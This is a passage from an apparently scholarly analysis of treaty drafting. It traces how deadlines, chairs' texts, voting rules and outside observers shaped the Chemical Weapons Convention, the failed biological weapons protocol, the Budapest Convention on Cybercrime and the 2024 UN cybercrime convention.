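| Final text, August 1992 | unchanged | almost unchanged | unchanged |

The American proposal of 1984, remembered for "anytime, anywhere" inspections, had two large gaps. First, it let a government refuse inspections at private sites, because the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In 1986 the United States extended mandatory inspection to private companies that supplied the government. The second gap was a panel on which both superpowers had permanent seats. Most delegations called the panel discriminatory, and in September 1989 the American ambassador conceded that it had little support.

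The Soviet Union at first rejected compulsory inspections. In 1986 Britain proposed a compromise that would let a state, in exceptional cases, offer an alternative to full access, such as photography or samples from outside the building. In 1987 the Soviet Union went further and accepted inspections that no state could refuse. Negotiators still had to settle who would decide if the inspected state offered an alternative and the other side found it inadequate. Most Western and Socialist countries wanted the inspection to go ahead with full access. China and India leaned towards letting the inspectors decide, and some non-aligned states preferred to refer the matter to the executive council.

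Some supporters then became cautious. In July 1991 the United States, with Australia, Britain and Japan, proposed longer delays and less than full access, largely to protect its own secret military sites. By 1992 some delegations would allow the inspected state only a few hours to prepare, others wanted 72 or 144 hours, and there was talk of six months. Positions on access ranged from nearly unrestricted entry to a flight over the site in exceptional cases.

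The chair's text fell between these positions, closer to the cautious end on time. The requesting state can keep the location secret until 12 hours before the inspectors land. They may then need up to 36 hours to reach the site, for a total of 48 hours. If the inspected state has security reasons unrelated to chemical weapons, it can delay access for up to 72 hours more. Once inspectors are inside, it may use "managed access", such as letting only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

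Several inspection provisions became weaker during the negotiations. The maximum delay rose from two days to five, which could be long enough to remove some evidence. The 1989 papers obliged the inspected state to admit an observer from the accusing state, but under the chair's text the two states had to agree on one. Some delegations had wanted the executive council to pass a formal verdict after each inspection. The text instead had the council review the findings and propose measures, because a formal decision might look like a public conviction.

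But the core survived, and the final clause is stronger than the 1984 draft in two respects. It covers both private and government sites, declared or not, and states have no right to refuse an inspection. It also lets an inspection proceed unless the council votes to stop it. One group of states had wanted the council to approve each inspection by a two-thirds majority. On the final treaty's 41-member council, 14 members could then have blocked an inspection by not voting for it. Under the adopted rule, 31 members must vote against an inspection within 12 hours to stop it.

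On the scoring sheet, the final clause gets 1 point for wording, because "every reasonable effort" softens the duty, and 1 each for precision and scope, since managed access is an exception that inspectors can contest. It gets 2 each for monitoring and institutions. The treaty forbids reservations to its articles but allows withdrawal after 90 days, which adds 1 point, for a total of 8 out of 12. The 1984 draft has the same combined score on the first five items, but with 2 for wording and 0 for scope. The negotiators accepted a somewhat weaker duty that applied much more widely.

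The largest concession on access came from the United States and its allies in July 1991. The United States had called for a target date two months earlier, but the end of the talks was still more than a year away and there was no chair's text yet. Hardly anything changed between June and August 1992, when time was shortest. Von Wagner explained that many delegations thought any longer delay would ruin the instrument. A late deadline therefore does not always produce new exceptions, at least where a large group of states defends a clearly stated number.

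Other clauses in the treaty better fit the expectation of late exceptions. The negotiators retained the ten-year limit for destroying weapons but, to keep Russia in, allowed a slower start and an extension, which the final text caps at five years. They also let states convert weapons factories to civilian use in cases of compelling need. They agreed on the tear gas rule, which had been in brackets for years, only in the last week before the June text. It bans riot control agents as a method of warfare but permits them for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Algeria read this as covering only policing at home, but the wording is not quite that restrictive, and Algeria had to put its reading on record.

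### Amending the technical annexes

The annexes to the convention contain the lists of chemicals and the detailed inspection rules. Because chemistry changes faster than treaties, most delegations wanted to update all the annexes without a new round of ratification. Others objected that inspections affect civil rights and that their parliaments had to approve any change.

The compromise in Article XV has two tracks. An ordinary amendment needs a conference at which no party votes against it, followed by ratification by every party that voted for it. Technical or administrative changes to the annexes can take a simpler route:

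1. A party sends its proposal to the organization's director-general, who evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The executive council examines it and recommends that the parties adopt or reject it.
3. The recommendation takes effect if no party objects within 90 days.
4. If a party does object, the conference of all the parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.
5. An approved change normally binds everyone 180 days later, without ratification.

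The rules on challenge inspection and the core of the confidentiality annex can be changed only through the slower amendment procedure. Peru warned that a single state could use this procedure to "fossilize" the provisions it covers, and the parties have never amended the main articles. In 2019 they used the simpler procedure to add the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned people in England the year before, to Schedule 1. States that insisted on consensus while negotiating the convention thus accepted voting on some later changes, but only where the subject looked technical.

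### What the deadline did

Galbraith (2015) uses the convention as a case study in *Deadlines as Behavior in Diplomacy and International Law*. For most of the talks, the negotiators had hardly any deadline; in the 1980s the UN General Assembly asked only for a treaty "at the earliest possible date". But in May 1991, US President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would call for a target date and, if necessary, continuous sessions. The negotiators agreed on one final year of talks. The target had no legal force, but Galbraith judges that it sped up the talks.

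Deadlines continued to influence states after the text was finished. Of the 165 states that signed, 154 did so in 1993. Four of the eleven later signatures came in April 1997, when the convention entered into force and closed for signature. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told the Senate what the United States would forfeit if it had not ratified by the time the convention entered into force. Galbraith thinks that she exaggerated, but that the deadline was critical in getting the treaty through a Senate generally hostile to such agreements. The deadlines for destroying weapons were less effective. The United States and Russia both missed even the extended deadline of April 2012. Russia finished only in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

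Galbraith compares this record with laboratory research in which people under a deadline become more closed-minded and respond more strongly to the threat of a loss. One lesson is that negotiators should not set a deadline too early when the subject is complex. The convention fits that advice, since its deadline came after years of work had left only a limited number of disputes. It also fits Pinfari's finding from peace talks that time pressure helps mainly with narrow, well-defined deadlocks. But one treaty cannot show what an earlier deadline would have done. In a shorter piece in *International Law as Behavior Symposium*, Galbraith calls the convention "only an example, not a strong demonstration".

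The speed also had a drawback. Iran said there had been too little time to define munitions and equipment more clearly, and Egypt worried that parties would not know exactly what they had to declare. Von Wagner put an interpretation in the committee's report instead of changing the article.

### The end of the Cold War and the Gulf War

Much evidence supports the sceptical view that the procedure merely recorded a change in politics. The Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections in 1987 because its own policy had changed, not because of anything in the rolling text. Iraq's use of gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens made the danger concrete. The Red Cross estimated that up to 5,000 civilians died in Halabja in March 1988. In early 1991 American and allied troops faced Iraq's arsenal. Bush made his announcement within three months of the end of that war, so even the deadline was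 partly a product of politics. The announcement also dropped the American demand for a right to retaliate with chemical weapons. According to the Conference on Disarmament note, compromises that summer made the ban total.

But politics alone does not explain the timing very well. Both wars were over by the start of 1992, when a fifth of the text was still in dispute. McCormack adds that the end of the Cold War made chemical weapons a less immediate concern for Europe and North America, which could just as easily have delayed an agreement. Secrecy does not explain the timing either, since the drafting had been closed to the public throughout.

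The effects of the deadline and the chair's text are harder to separate. The amendment article offers a rough comparison. An Indian diplomat, Anil Wadhwa, led most of the talks on it in the ordinary way, and the committee adopted it on June 19, three days before the chair's text appeared. The deadline and Wadhwa's patient work were enough to settle that article, but the chair had to write the compromise on unlisted plants and export controls. Most plausibly, politics made a strong ban possible and put compulsory inspections into it. The deadline and the chair's text turned that possibility into a treaty in 1992 and shaped some of its compromises.

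### The biological weapons protocol

A later negotiation used nearly the same method and failed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system. In January 1995 its parties began to negotiate a protocol to add one, again in Geneva and by consensus. They moved to a rolling text in 1997 and aimed to finish before a review conference in November 2001. Their chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had led the 1992 talks on the executive council of the chemical weapons organization.

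In March 2001, with many brackets still in place, Tóth issued a complete text with his own compromises. It provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. Many delegations were ready to use it as the basis for a final deal. On July 25 the United States rejected it and said no amendments could make it acceptable. The American delegation argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk. The talks stopped, and in December the United States proposed to end the group's mandate.

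A chair's package text works only if every state with a veto prefers it to no agreement. The texts of 1992 and 2001 had the same form, but in 1992 the reluctant states had reason to fear having no treaty. France warned them that failure would bring tighter export controls and perhaps unilateral force. In 2001 the United States preferred no protocol to the one proposed, so the approaching deadline put no pressure on it.

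The two negotiations differed in more than procedure. A ban on biological weapons is harder to verify than a ban on chemical weapons, because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity and destroy the evidence quickly. The American drug industry was also hostile to routine visits, unlike the chemical industry a decade earlier. A voting rule would have let the other states adopt the protocol over American objections, but inspectors would then have had no access to the United States, which had the world's largest biotechnology industry.

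## The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and its Second Protocol

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in November 2001 and was the first treaty on computer crime. Its parties must outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, give their police certain powers to collect electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. The negotiation took place in the Council of Europe, an organization of European states that is separate from the EU and best known for its human rights court. The Council's experts drafted in private for three years and then began to publish their drafts, so researchers can compare the text before and after outsiders could read it.

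### The expert committee

According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the organization's crime committee decided in November 1996 that a binding treaty was necessary. Governments set up a Committee of Experts on Crime in Cyberspace on February 4, 1997, and it started work that April. Its mandate covered offences, coercive powers such as search and interception, special duties for internet service providers, jurisdiction, and cooperation between states, but had no item on privacy or safeguards for suspects.

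Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States took part alongside the European members. The United States was formally an observer, but the U.S. Department of Justice explains in its *Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* that American officials attended both the drafting and the plenary sessions, and that they "had a real voice" because the committee generally worked by consensus rather than by a vote of member states. Companies and campaign groups had no seat. In a 2001 note, the law firm WilmerHale described the committee's membership as heavily weighted towards law enforcement.

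The committee was due to finish by the end of 1999, but governments gave it another year. In late April 2000 the Council of Europe released its *Draft Convention on Cyber-crime (Draft N° 19)* (2000) for comment. By then the experts had held at least seven of their ten plenary meetings and ten of their fifteen drafting meetings. Pinsent Masons' *Group asks for delay of draft cybercrime convention* reports that a group of technology executives called the release "unprecedented" and asked for more time. The committee published a new draft after each later plenary, but the meetings remained closed.

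### The attacks of September 2001

*The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes, 2023) connects the convention's closed drafting with the terrorist attacks on the United States, saying that it "took place shortly after 9-11", when police cooperation was paramount. But the crime committee approved the final draft on June 22, 2001, before the attacks, according to *Approval of the Final Draft of the Cyber-Crime Convention* (Gentile, 2001). Gentile expected governments to adopt it that September. The Council of Europe's April 2000 press release, *Crime in Cyberspace*, had already mentioned that the convention could be signed as early as autumn 2001.

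Only the formal steps came after the attacks. Governments adopted the convention on November 8, and 30 states signed it in Budapest on November 23. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) quotes the main paragraph of the signed safeguards clause, which is identical to the May 2001 version. The attacks may have made governments more eager to sign, but they do not explain what the clause requires.

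### The safeguards clause from draft to draft

Four later versions make it possible to date the changes: *Draft N° 22 REV.* (2000) of October 2, *Draft N° 24 REV. 2* (2000) of November 19, *Draft N° 25 REV.* (2000) of December 22, and the text in the committee's *Final Activity Report* (2001) of May 25. In the last two, the safeguards are in Article 15.

| Version | Safeguards on police powers |
|---|---|
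| April 2000 | whatever national law provides, repeated article by article |
| October 2000 | the same rule, in one general clause |
| November 2000 | national law, "with due regard for" human rights and, "where applicable", proportionality |
| December 2000 | the same, with a reference to international human rights instruments |
| May 2001 | national law that "shall provide for" adequate protection of human rights and "shall incorporate" proportionality; independent supervision, stated grounds and time limits "as appropriate" |

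A state with no safeguards at all would have complied with the clause as drafted in April 2000. On October 18, thirty organizations signed the Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Member Letter on Council of Europe Convention on Cyber-Crime* (2000). They objected to the "closed process" and complained that no independent judge had to review a search beforehand. The drafters added human rights and proportionality to the clause a month later. The campaign's members were not satisfied and sent a second letter in December, *Member Letter on Council of Europe Convention on Cyber-Crime Version 24.2* (2000).

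In March 2001 the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, criticized the December clause in *Opinion 4/2001 On the Council of Europe's Draft Convention on Cyber-crime*. It pointed out that the clause still did not require any safeguards to exist. This mattered most for parties outside Europe, which the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind. The Working Party also feared that the words "due", "adequate" and "where applicable" would lower the standard of protection.

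A month later, in *Draft Convention on Cyber-crime* (2001), the Council of Europe Parliamentary Assembly proposed a replacement that would have required independent control in every case, based on factual findings about the crime and naming the person whose privacy was at stake.

The May text removed "where applicable", which addressed the authorities' first objection. It adopted only part of what the Assembly wanted. The clause includes independent supervision but qualifies it with "as appropriate in view of the nature of the power", and it omits the requirements about facts and named persons.

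The draft published in April required the authorities to inform the person in charge of a computer about a search as soon as reasonably practicable. This safeguard was in square brackets in October and had been removed by November.

Data protection was the hardest point. The data protection authorities wanted the treaty to include rules on personal data. Two delegations proposed letting a state refuse to send evidence to a country without adequate data protection, but several others objected. A compromise would have required the receiving state to use the evidence only for the stated investigation unless the sending state agreed otherwise. One delegation rejected it, and the experts passed the dispute on unresolved. The preamble of the signed *Convention on Cybercrime*, which creates no duties, cites two recommendations on personal data that were still in brackets in May.

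### What service providers must do

The April draft had only the words "under discussion" where the interception article would go. The October draft would have let police compel a provider to record the content of communications, or to help them do so, and did not mention the provider's technical ability. In November the experts added "within its technical ability". By December the phrase was "within existing technical capability", with a footnote explaining that providers need not acquire or develop new abilities.

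Other changes made that autumn match complaints. The October draft contained a bracketed power to make people process data to produce the information police wanted. Campaign groups feared that this and a related search power would force suspects to hand over encryption keys. That power was gone in November, though the police could still order anyone who knew how a system was protected to help with a search. Security specialists had warned that the article on "illegal devices" would criminalize the software they used for testing. In November the experts renamed it "misuse of devices" and exempted authorized testing.

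The dispute over stored data was partly a misunderstanding. Campaign groups and data protection authorities believed that earlier drafts obliged providers to keep records of all their customers' traffic. The drafts published in April and October dealt with preserving data that a provider already held, for use in an investigation, but their wording was loose enough to cause alarm. A footnote in the December draft ruled out general data retention. In May the experts limited preservation orders to renewable periods of 90 days, after the Assembly asked for a range of 60 days to a year.

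The convention does not give providers a right to payment for their help. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, such a right conflicted with the law of some negotiating states and seemed unworkable for small countries. The convention instead requires parties to consider the effect on third parties, as far as the public interest allows.

### Whose objections counted

American officials met technology companies and public interest groups repeatedly in 2000 and 2001, and the Department of Justice reports that it consequently "sought and obtained several important revisions". But members of the Global Internet Liberty Campaign wrote in a June 2001 letter that, according to the same department, the experts continued "to resist our recommendations". European telecoms operators were still raising concerns that spring, as Agence Europe reported in *Public telecommunications operators dispute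 some parts of the Council of Europe draft* (2001).

Both accounts can be true. The experts mostly accepted changes that did little to hinder the police, such as an exemption for security testers or a limit on what providers must build. They refused those that would have stopped an investigation, such as requiring a judge's approval before every search or a right to withhold evidence on data protection grounds. Companies and campaigners also wanted many of the same changes, so it is hard to say which group was responsible for a given change. The data protection authorities explained the remaining defects differently. Statewatch's *EU data protection working party criticises CoE convention in cyber crime* quotes their view that the Council of Europe had not made the best use of the available expertise.

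The drafts do not show who proposed each change, so the evidence that outside readers affected the text is mainly timing. That evidence is fairly strong for the safeguards clause. After more than three years of work, the experts still left safeguards entirely to national law. In the seven months after the campaign groups' first letter, they rewrote the clause three times, each time in the direction the critics wanted. The evidence is weaker for the interception article, which was new in October and would probably have needed polishing anyway.

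The end date was approaching over the same months, so it is a rival explanation. It certainly affected another clause, on racist propaganda online. In December 2000 a large majority of delegations wanted to outlaw such propaganda, but the experts noted "insufficient time for detailed discussions" and suggested a separate protocol. By May they also cited some delegations' concerns about freedom of expression.

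### Precise powers and vague rights

Critics often say that when police and justice officials draft in closed meetings, they make powers precise and leave rights vague. As a rough test, the table uses the scoring sheet to compare the safeguards clause with the article on preserving stored data, each in the April 2000 draft and in its final form.

| Item | Safeguards, April 2000 | Safeguards, final | Preservation, April 2000 | Preservation, final |
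|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of duties | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Precision | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Scope and exceptions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Institutions with powers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on opt-outs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The 90-day limit earned the preservation article its extra point for precision. The final safeguards clause scores only 1 for precision because "adequate" and "as appropriate" are open to interpretation. Both gained a point for institutions because the crime committee can recommend amendments after a review. Parties may make only the reservations the convention lists, none of which covers either article, but they can leave the convention on about three months' notice.

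The criticism is therefore right about the first public draft, and publication narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Secrecy can't fully explain the remaining gap, since the experts had been publishing drafts for a year. The contrast is also less sharp elsewhere in the treaty. Each state decides which offences are serious enough for interception. The crimes cover only acts committed "without right", which each state defines largely for itself. States may also opt out of parts of some offences. For example, the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists a reservation Argentina made in 2018 on the possession of hacking tools.

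The drafters argue that a treaty for many legal systems has to be general. The experts defended the reservations similarly in their final report, writing that computer crime was a new subject for many states and that they wanted as many as possible to join. The Department of Justice says that the explanatory report supplies the detail. But the data protection authorities had already written in March 2001 that explanations cannot replace clarity in the text itself, and the explanatory report is expressly not an authoritative interpretation of the convention.

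The defence's larger weakness is that differences between legal systems did not stop the experts from agreeing on a 90-day limit, or on a contact point in every country that police can reach at any hour. They agreed on the details their own work required. The 1997 mandate had directed them towards investigative powers from the start, so the imbalance may have resulted as much from who sat on the committee and what governments asked of it as from negotiating in private.

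The clause does have some force when a state wants to join. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo explain that if the applicant is neither a member of the Council of Europe nor an original negotiator of the convention, the Council examines its safeguards and every existing party must consent. By January 2025 the convention had 78 parties, not including China, India or Russia. Russia had promoted a rival treaty at the UN.

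### The Second Additional Protocol

Police increasingly needed data that companies stored abroad, and ordinary requests between governments were slow. In June 2017 the committee of the convention's parties approved the *Terms of Reference for the Preparation of a Draft 2nd Additional Protocol*. The first protocol, of 2003, covers racist and xenophobic material. The drafters of the second were again government representatives. The heads of the national delegations appointed them, and the committee's officers also took part, according to the Council of Europe's *Protocol negotiations*. The drafters held more than ninety sessions between September 2017 and May 2021, and six rounds of consultation with outsiders.

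Campaign groups objected early, reminding the Council of Europe's Secretary General in an open letter of April 2018, *Cybercrime negotiations and transparency*, that the Council's committees were normally open to civil society observers. The consultations left little time for the most sensitive article, on personal data, which the drafters published only in the last round, in April 2021. The committee approved the whole protocol in May.

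The European Data Protection Board, successor to the EU body that criticized the convention in 2001, wanted a judicial authority in the provider's country to be involved when foreign police ask the provider directly for customer details. The protocol makes this optional. A state may require that a prosecutor, a judge or another independent authority supervise such orders, or that the police notify its government at the same time. A state may also opt out of direct requests altogether.

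The protocol, however, covers personal data in far more detail than the convention does. Article 14 limits the purposes for which authorities may use the data they receive. It also sets rules on accuracy, sensitive data, security breaches, automated decisions and passing data on to others. It gives people rights to notice, access, correction and a remedy, with some restrictions, and requires each party to have independent oversight. Some terms remain open to interpretation. For example, authorities may keep data only as long as "necessary and appropriate".

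In closed meetings, police and justice officials thus produced a detailed text on rights, which counts against the simple form of the criticism. Two delegations had asked for a right to refuse transfers in 2001 and lost. Twenty years later, EU members needed safeguards to make the transfers lawful under their own rules, and this is the most likely reason the protocol includes them. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo link the protocol's attention to data protection to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws elsewhere.

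In exchange for the data protection safeguards in Article 14 of the Second Protocol, parties must generally accept that the article satisfies their national rules on sending data abroad, and they may not demand further authorization. A party can suspend transfers only if it has substantial evidence of a systematic or material breach, or of an imminent material breach. Parties may also agree to apply a different data protection agreement between themselves.

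The protocol opened for signature on May 12, 2022, and the United States signed that day, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *United States Signs Protocol to Strengthen International Law Enforcement Cooperation*. The protocol needs five parties to enter into force, but fifteen months after it opened, only Serbia and Japan had ratified it. According to the Council of Europe's *T-CY Plenaries* page, the 2026 agenda of the parties' committee included papers on making requests under two of the protocol's articles, one of which covers emergencies.

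## The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, 2019–2026

In October 2017 Russia sent the other members of the United Nations a complete draft treaty on cybercrime, as an alternative to the Budapest Convention. The treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted seven years later is closer to the Budapest Convention than to the Russian draft. It obliges its parties to outlaw eleven kinds of conduct, give their police powers over electronic data and share electronic evidence with one another. Many of the governments that most influenced the treaty had voted against holding the talks.

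### Two votes on the mandate

The Assembly's Third Committee, which handles social and human rights questions and includes every member state, first approved the talks on November 18, 2019, by 88 votes to 58, with 34 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019). The full Assembly confirmed the decision in late December by a narrower margin, 79 to 60. In the debate, reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Approves $3.07 Billion Programme Budget as It Adopts 22 Resolutions*, the EU warned that talks begun without consensus would lead to a treaty with lower standards. Russia replied that "the era of club agreements" had to end, and China said that a UN treaty would fill a legal gap and help developing countries in particular.

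The mandate called for a "comprehensive" convention on the criminal use of information and communications technologies and set no end date or voting rule. Four years later, Russia cited the Oxford and Collins dictionaries to argue that a "comprehensive" treaty had to cover many more crimes. This account comes from *So Close, So Far* (Bannelier and Lostri, 2024). Bannelier attended the talks as an observer.

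### The two-thirds rule

The pandemic delayed the first organizational meeting until May 2021. Russia and its allies proposed an Algerian diplomat, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, as chair. The United States and Europe opposed her and lost, though Propp and Kennedy-Mayo judge that she proved fair-minded.

Russia then took a resolution on procedure straight to the Assembly while other states still expected consultations. Under the draft, delegates were to seek consensus but otherwise follow the Assembly's own rules, which Brazil and others understood to mean a simple majority. Brazil objected that this could deny a say to as many as 49% of the members, according to the UN General Assembly's *71st plenary meeting* (2021). Brazil's amendment passed by 88 to 42, with 32 abstentions. It allowed the committee to decide by two-thirds of the states present and voting, but only after the chair had announced,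 on a decision of the committee's elected officers, that every effort at consensus had failed.

Abstentions do not count under this rule, so a proposal needs two votes in favour for every vote against. If the 58 states that opposed the talks in the Third Committee had also opposed the finished treaty, its sponsors would have needed 116 votes, 28 more than they had won in 2019. Under a simple majority, their 88 votes would have been enough. Opponents of the talks were no better placed, since Tennant (2024), in *Endgame*, counted 91 states that had joined the Budapest Convention or had an invitation to join, less than half of the UN's 193 members. Both camps therefore had to win over states in the middle, such as Brazil, India, South Africa and the Caribbean countries, many of which mainly wanted technical help and cooperation.

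A third of the voters could block a text in the committee, but not necessarily for good. Tennant expected that if the committee produced nothing, states might submit rival drafts to the Assembly, where a simple majority could adopt one. Western governments thus had a much weaker veto than the United States had in the biological weapons talks of 2001. Khasanova (2025) describes in *Cybercrime Negotiations* how the United States moved from rejecting the treaty to bargaining over it once the talks were clearly going ahead with wide support.

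### What observers could do

The Russian text would have let any single state keep out a company or campaign group that lacked standing UN accreditation. A British amendment, which passed by 82 to 33 with 43 abstentions, let the committee make the final decision instead. The UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2021) sets out the rules. Groups with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council, such as Human Rights Watch, only had to register. Others had to be on a list that the chair drew up and states could object to. If a government asked why another had objected, only that government, the chair and the secretariat, which was the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), were told the general reason. In July 2022, groups that had missed the registration period unsuccessfully asked the committee to reopen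 it.

Accredited outside organizations had more access than the Budapest drafters had allowed. At the New York meetings, each organization could send one delegate into the room on a first-come, first-served basis, according to UNODC's *General information*. Organizations without a seat of their own spoke from a shared one, behind a nameplate reading "Stakeholder". The secretariat published written submissions, including comments on individual articles from companies such as Microsoft. The UN broadcast the plenary meetings online.

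The chair also held five consultations for outsiders between the sessions. Outsiders could apply to join the panels and question governments' proposals at length, but government attendance varied. Only 61 states attended the March 2023 consultation, compared with 149 at the formal session that January. These figures come from a timeline by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that took part.

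In January 2023 Mebarki moved the most disputed articles into informal groups that excluded non-governmental organizations, so these observers could not follow the hardest bargaining. The articles included those on intercepting messages, collecting data in real time, and proposed crimes such as extremism and "incitement to subversion".

The list of crimes shrank, despite campaigners' fears that the closed groups would lengthen it. The negotiating document of November 2022, which compiled states' proposals, contained nearly 30 crimes. The chair's first full draft, the "zero draft" of May 2023, had only about a dozen. Both observers and Western governments had asked for such cuts, and the chair decided what to leave out, so the change is little evidence of who persuaded her. But it is evidence against the idea that excluding observers always favours those who want broader police powers.

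### Drafts without compromises

The zero draft tied police powers and cooperation between states to the offences in its Articles 6 to 16. Mebarki's revised draft of November 2023 removed the reference to those articles in several places, which Tennant considered a dangerous widening of scope. Under the revised draft, states would share electronic evidence of the convention's offences and of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

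The four-year threshold comes from the UN's 2000 convention on organized crime. That treaty generally also requires the crime to cross borders and involve an organized group, but the new draft had neither condition. Tennant gives the example of two countries that both treat homosexuality as a serious crime and could use the new treaty to exchange evidence about it.

Mebarki offered no new compromise on the points where states were furthest apart. She left them in italics and said she wanted informal talks to continue. Her draft was therefore not the kind of chair's text that von Wagner wrote for the chemical weapons talks in 1992. Delegates arrived at what was meant to be their last session with the main disputes still open.

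### The failed session of February 2024

The concluding session ran from January 29 to February 9, 2024, and some days lasted more than 14 hours. It ended without agreement on the list of crimes, the sharing of evidence, the human rights clauses or even the title. In a note on the draft, UNODC recorded that some articles marked as agreed still depended on whether the treaty would use the word "cybercrime".

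Early in February, Russia offered to replace several disputed crimes with a single article covering terrorism, extremism, drug trafficking, "rehabilitation of Nazism" and many other offenses when committed using information technology. The chair suggested leaving additional crimes to a later protocol. Western states disliked the idea, and Russia wanted guarantees that the protocol talks would happen.

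The chair's proposal on evidence still covered any serious crime. Canada objected on behalf of 63 states and the EU that no other UN criminal law treaty had "such broad and ambiguous parameters". It also proposed a clause to prevent the convention from being interpreted as permitting or facilitating the repression of expression, belief, assembly or association, or persecution based on personal characteristics. Russia and others replied that a crime treaty should not contain human rights provisions.

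Delegates settled one old dispute, over personal data. The EU had said it could not cooperate without strong guarantees, while the United States denied that data protection was a universally recognized right. The compromise lets a state transfer personal data only in line with its own law or its international obligations. It ended the split among Western governments but set no common standard of protection.

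The committee agreed to meet for ten more days. It had missed its own closing date of February 9, but the Assembly had given it until the end of the 78th session in September to deliver a draft. Tennant had listed an extension among the possible outcomes before the committee's session began. If delegates also expected one, they had little reason to concede by February 9.

### Seven votes in August

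The committee met again in New York from late July. Several states still wanted to weaken the rights clause, by then Article 6(2). Iraq proposed deleting it, and Egypt and the Caribbean states wanted to remove its list of specific freedoms. CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime* describes the final positions. Costa Rica asked for an explicit right to refuse legal assistance for political offences. France, Canada and the United States supported the proposal, but Russia, Nigeria and Pakistan opposed it, and it did not get into the text.

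On August 8, the day before the session closed, Iran asked for votes on deleting disputed provisions in four articles. Two, on human rights and on safeguards for police powers, were the core of the Western demands. The other two dealt with child abuse material and intimate images. Iran and many other states believed that the exceptions in these articles and the words "without right" left loopholes, while Japan defended the wording as protecting free expression. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo count seven votes, the first in the negotiation of a UN crime convention. Each time, only about twenty states voted against the safeguards.

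Those twenty states could have blocked the treaty under a strict consensus rule until the others gave up some of the safeguards, but under the two-thirds rule they could only force a vote and lose it. The two-thirds rule also made it hard to remove words already in the draft, because a deletion needed at least twice as many votes for it as against it.

The committee then adopted the whole convention without a vote. Russia did not block it but dissociated itself from the title and complained of "artificial time pressure" and a "moralising approach" to human rights, according to a machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *(18th meeting) Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024). Bannelier and Lostri had pointed out in March that Russia had started the process and had no interest in its failure, but they considered the outcome uncertain. Western states needed the treaty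 less because they had the Budapest Convention, and this probably helped them as much as the voting rule did.

### What the extra months changed

| Disputed point | Revised draft, November 2023 | Proposals in February 2024 | Adopted text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rights clause | a general duty to respect human rights, not yet agreed | Canada's ban on readings that permit repression or persecution | a ban on readings that permit "suppression" of rights, with no mention of persecution |
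| Safeguards on police powers | national law consistent with human rights obligations, and proportionality, for the police powers chapter | still disputed | the same, and also for help given to other states |
| Evidence-sharing | the convention's offences and any serious crime | the same, naming crimes under other UN treaties | the convention's offences and serious crimes |
| Additional crimes | a vague article on offences under other treaties | Russia's catch-all article | offences under UN treaties that a state has already joined, with a protocol possible later |

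The rights clause gained the most. Article 6(2) names the freedoms of expression, conscience, opinion, religion or belief, peaceful assembly and association. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo say that no earlier UN criminal law convention had such a clause. Negotiators kept the core of Canada's proposal but dropped its passage on discrimination and persecution and added the phrase "in accordance with applicable international human rights law". The chair had suggested similar words to reassure the doubters.

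The four-year threshold for evidence-sharing did not change, although 63 states and the EU had objected to the broad scope. Many Western and Latin American governments had already indicated they could accept broad evidence-sharing if the safeguards were strong. A trade of broad evidence-sharing for strong safeguards would explain both results, but the drafts do not prove that one took place.

It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the extra time. Nobody had called a vote before August, so nobody knew how many states would vote against the rights clause. Many governments criticized it in debate, but only about twenty voted to remove it. Some of the other critics may have changed their minds between February and August, or may have wanted softer wording rather than deletion. A vote in February might have revealed the same weak opposition, but it might also have driven the losing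 states out of the treaty, which would have defeated the purpose of a global convention.

### Critics, supporters and the Budapest text

Rights groups and technology companies made unusually similar demands. They wanted the treaty to cover only crimes that require a computer, such as hacking, and to limit police powers and cooperation to those crimes. They also asked for detailed safeguards, a duty to notify people whose data the police had obtained, and an exemption for security researchers. They got little of this. The convention covers grooming, intimate images and money laundering as well as hacking, and its police powers extend to electronic evidence of any offence. It contains no duty of notification and no exemption for security researchers, though the article on prevention mentions them approvingly.

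| Point | UN convention | Budapest Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Rights clause for the whole treaty | Article 6 | none, only a passage in the preamble |
| Safeguards on police powers | national law consistent with each state's human rights obligations | national law that must give "adequate protection" and reflect named human rights treaties |
| Police powers | cover electronic evidence of any crime | the same |
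| Evidence-sharing | the convention's offences and crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years | any crime |
| Joining | open to every UN member | existing parties must consent to most outside applicants |

The UN text is therefore narrower than the Budapest text on evidence-sharing and stronger in having a general rights clause, but its safeguards article is weaker. The article lists judicial or other independent review, the right to a remedy and proportionality, but the UN's human rights office complained that governments could decide when and how to apply these conditions. Its reference to a state's own obligations also binds some countries less than others, since China, for example, is not a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The two safeguards articles still earn the same points for wording (2), precision (1) and scope (1), because the scoring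 sheet is too coarse to reflect the absence of "adequate protection" from the UN article.

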